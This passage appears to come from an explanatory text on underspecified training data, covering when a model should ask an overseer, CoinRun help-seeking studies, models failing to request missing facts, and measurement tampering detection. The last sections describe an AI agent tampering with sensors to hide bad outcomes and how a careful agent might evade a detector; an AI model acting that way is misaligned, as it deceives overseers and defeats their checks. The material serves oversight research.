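If the overseer is wrong 30% of the time, the answer is worth nothing. Even after they say "brightness", the tank rule still has a probability of 63%. The model would use the tank rule whatever they said, so it has no reason to ask. In general, if p is the probability of the favoured rule, e is the error rate (at most one half) and L is the loss from using the wrong rule, the value of one answer is

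L × (1 − p − e)

or zero if this is negative. An answer is useful only if the overseer is wrong less often than the model would be without asking.

| Overseer's error rate | Value when the model favours one rule at 80% | Value when the rules are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 |
| 20% | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | 0 | 20 |
| 45% | 0 | 5 |

The right-hand column is the natural one to use when two rules fit the source data equally well. In that case, any answer more reliable than a coin toss has some value. If labelling a photograph takes 15 seconds and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, one question is worth asking if avoiding the wrong rule is worth more than about 38 seconds of the overseer's time. That is nearly always true for a classifier that anyone intends to use. The burden of asking becomes a serious objection when target data are expensive, when the model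 has to ask repeatedly, or when the answers are poor.

The calculation relies on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A bird classifier that has learned to rely on backgrounds might give that rule a probability of 99%, which makes even a perfect answer appear worth only 1 unit. The developer can also misjudge how often the overseer is wrong. If the model gives the tank rule a probability of 80% and is set to assume a 10% error rate when the true rate is 30%, it will follow every answer and lose 30 units on average, compared with 20 if it hadn't asked.

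Several unreliable answers can be worth having when one is not. With an error rate of 30% and the tank rule at 80%, two independent answers are worth 2.6 units, three are worth 4.7 and five are worth 8.1. At a cost of 1 unit each, five questions are worth asking, but a program that evaluates only the next question would not ask the first. If the answers share the same errors, the extra ones may add nothing.

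Unequal losses can also make an unreliable answer useful. Suppose that using the tank rule when the overseer meant brightness causes a loss of 400 units, while the opposite mistake still causes a loss of 100. Without an answer, either choice has an expected loss of 80. Following an overseer who is wrong 30% of the time reduces this to 48, so the answer is now worth 32 units, though it was worth nothing when the losses were equal.

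### The most an explanation can add

A developer can use similar reasoning to find out whether an explanation is worth showing. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows every relevant probability and always makes the best choice. The most that anyone could gain from the available information is the difference between how well this decision-maker does with all of it and with none.

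In their example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy, which scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Guo and colleagues estimated from hospital records that an ideal decision-maker would gain about 0.12 by using the patient's data, roughly a quarter of the score without the data. Had the gain been close to zero, there would have been little point in testing explanations for this decision. They had to group similar cases to get the estimate. Because no two X-rays are identical, an ideal decision-maker could otherwise appear to predict every outcome perfectly.

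They also prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation. A program computes it from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so it adds no information about the disease beyond what those contain. People may still benefit because they overlook things in the data. But a review they cite, which combines 370 results from 106 experiments on decisions made with AI, found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

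The proof doesn't apply directly to an overseer choosing between two classifiers. The overseer sees the photograph but not the workings of the networks, so a saliency map can give them information that the photograph doesn't. The upper limit still applies. In the example with an 80% tank rule, no explanation can be worth more than 20 units, the whole expected loss. If people who see the maps reduce that loss to 15 units, the maps are worth 5 units, a quarter of the possible gain, and the developer can compare that with the cost of showing them.

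### Asking too late, or not at all

A model also has to recognise when a question is worth asking. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied this in CoinRun, a game where agents learn to run to the right because the coin is always there. They moved the coin to random places on each level and let the agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take. A second agent, trained on such levels, then chose the action.

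Help improved the agent's results even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, where "get the coin" and "run to the right" require different actions. Five ways of measuring its uncertainty gave much the same result, and asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of them.

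The researchers next used a program that detects unusual observations. Running it on the raw screen barely improved on the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Running it on the agent's internal representation of the screen did about as well as asking at random, but the requests were unrelated to the coin.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than all the other methods. The one given the raw screen asked in 11.4% of the steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The researchers suspect that the agent's representation did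 not include the coin, in which case no measure of the agent's uncertainty could have led it to ask about the coin.

This is again the problem of having only one hypothesis. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on the same kind of levels. When the coin was moved, it did only 3.63% better than their baseline, possibly because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Their ACE agent also explored levels where the coin was elsewhere, but received no rewards there. In a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. An agent that has both goals as hypotheses can at least detect when they call for different actions, and ask then.

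Language models have a similar weakness. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on 1,311 mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed either a necessary fact or the question itself. Removing a fact is like asking how many tiles a living room needs and giving only its length. The models asked for the missing information in about a quarter of cases, and in about half when the instructions told them to ask if they needed to.

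Needless questions were much less common, with models asking on 0% to 8% of complete problems, depending on the model and the instructions. They can still add up when most requests are complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests lack something, and a model asks about half of these and 5% of the rest. It will guess 50 times and ask 45 unnecessary questions. Whether it should ask more readily depends on how much worse a wrong guess is than an interruption.

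Models also used more computing time when they failed to ask for a missing fact. Their reasoning was longer on average than on complete problems, up to 2.6 times as long for OpenAI's o3-mini. Training on examples helped models learn to ask, but Huang and colleagues found that training on long chains of reasoning could weaken this ability. All five models are well behind today's, so current rates may be quite different. The missing information was always a fact or goal that the problem plainly needed, whereas a spurious feature is harder to notice because the model already has an answer that fits everything it has seen.

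### Declining to answer

A model with rival hypotheses could also act only when they agree. Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole set of classifiers to estimate uncertainty instead of choosing one. If the tank and brightness classifiers label a photograph differently, the program would leave it unlabeled and pass it to a person.

The drawback is that a person has to keep reviewing photographs indefinitely. If the classifiers disagree about one photograph in ten, a system that handles 1,000 a day sends 100 to a person every day. At 5 seconds each, that takes more than eight minutes a day, while labelling 16 disagreement examples to choose a classifier takes 80 seconds once. But the photographs that the program declines are also disagreement examples. If it records the person's answers, it will soon have enough labels to choose between the classifiers without asking any extra questions.

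When both rules might be wrong, declining to act where they disagree is safer than choosing between them, because at least some of their mistakes will fall there. Declining gives no protection where both rules give the same wrong answer. It also helps only if doing nothing is safe, which is true for a program that sorts photographs but perhaps not for a robot holding a full cup of coffee.

Sometimes a model can satisfy both hypotheses. In CoinRun, an agent could run to the right-hand wall and then go back for the coin. The coin has to come second because collecting it ends the level. This takes some time but doesn't require an answer from the overseer. It works only when the two goals are compatible. For example, no single label for a dark tank can satisfy both the tank rule and the brightness rule.

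### Letting another AI answer

Using an AI to answer the questions would make them almost free, but an answer is only useful if it could change which rule the model chooses. If the model assigns the tank rule a probability of 80% and the AI answerer is wrong 30% of the time, the tank rule remains the more likely one even when the AI answers against it, so the answer has no value.

The AI helper in the CoinRun experiment was useful because the researchers had trained it with rewards on levels where the coin could be anywhere, so it had already learned the intended goal. An AI trained on the same underspecified data would probably have run to the right as well. A general language model may do better on tanks, since its training data includes a lot of text about what people usually want from a tank detector. But it has no information about what a particular overseer wants unless somebody has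 provided it, and different language models often make the same mistakes.

### When the structure of the problem gives the answer

Occasionally nobody has to answer, because the developer knows in advance how the right rule differs from the wrong one. Daniels and colleagues use this knowledge for *measurement tampering detection*. Suppose several sensors report whether a diamond is still in its vault, and an AI agent could interfere with them. In the trusted data, the sensors are always accurate, so "the diamond is there" and "all the sensors indicate that it is there" are perfectly correlated, and a classifier could learn either.

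In the untrusted data, the agent may tamper with the sensors to hide a bad outcome, but it never tampers when the outcome is good. The two rules can therefore disagree in only one direction, when the sensors indicate a good outcome but the actual outcome is bad. So the developer trains two heads to disagree in that direction and keeps the one that predicts a bad outcome when they disagree. This requires no human labels for the untrusted data.

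The researchers tested the idea on two existing datasets, one about a diamond in a vault and one of generated stories, in which about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes. They used AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each method separated real good outcomes from fake ones. A rival method, probing for evidence of tampering, scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond data. On the stories, ACE also trailed it but clearly outperformed two simpler methods, one of which learned only from the trusted data. DivDis also beat the simpler methods, but not ACE.

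The rival method learns from untrusted cases in which the sensors contradict one another, an advantage that might not last. These contradictions occur when an agent tampers with some sensors and misses others. ACE doesn't use those cases, so it might still work against an agent careful enough to avoid creating contradictions. Nobody has shown this yet, because the experiment did not include such an agent.

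The choice of head depends on the assumption that the two rules disagree in only one direction. They could also disagree in the other direction if sensors sometimes failed by accident and reported a diamond missing when it was there. The untrusted cases were also harder overall than the trusted ones, and Daniels and colleagues warn that this could make the heads disagree about cases without tampering. The head that output "no" might then be rejecting difficult cases rather than fake ones, and the developer couldn't tell without labels from the untrusted data.
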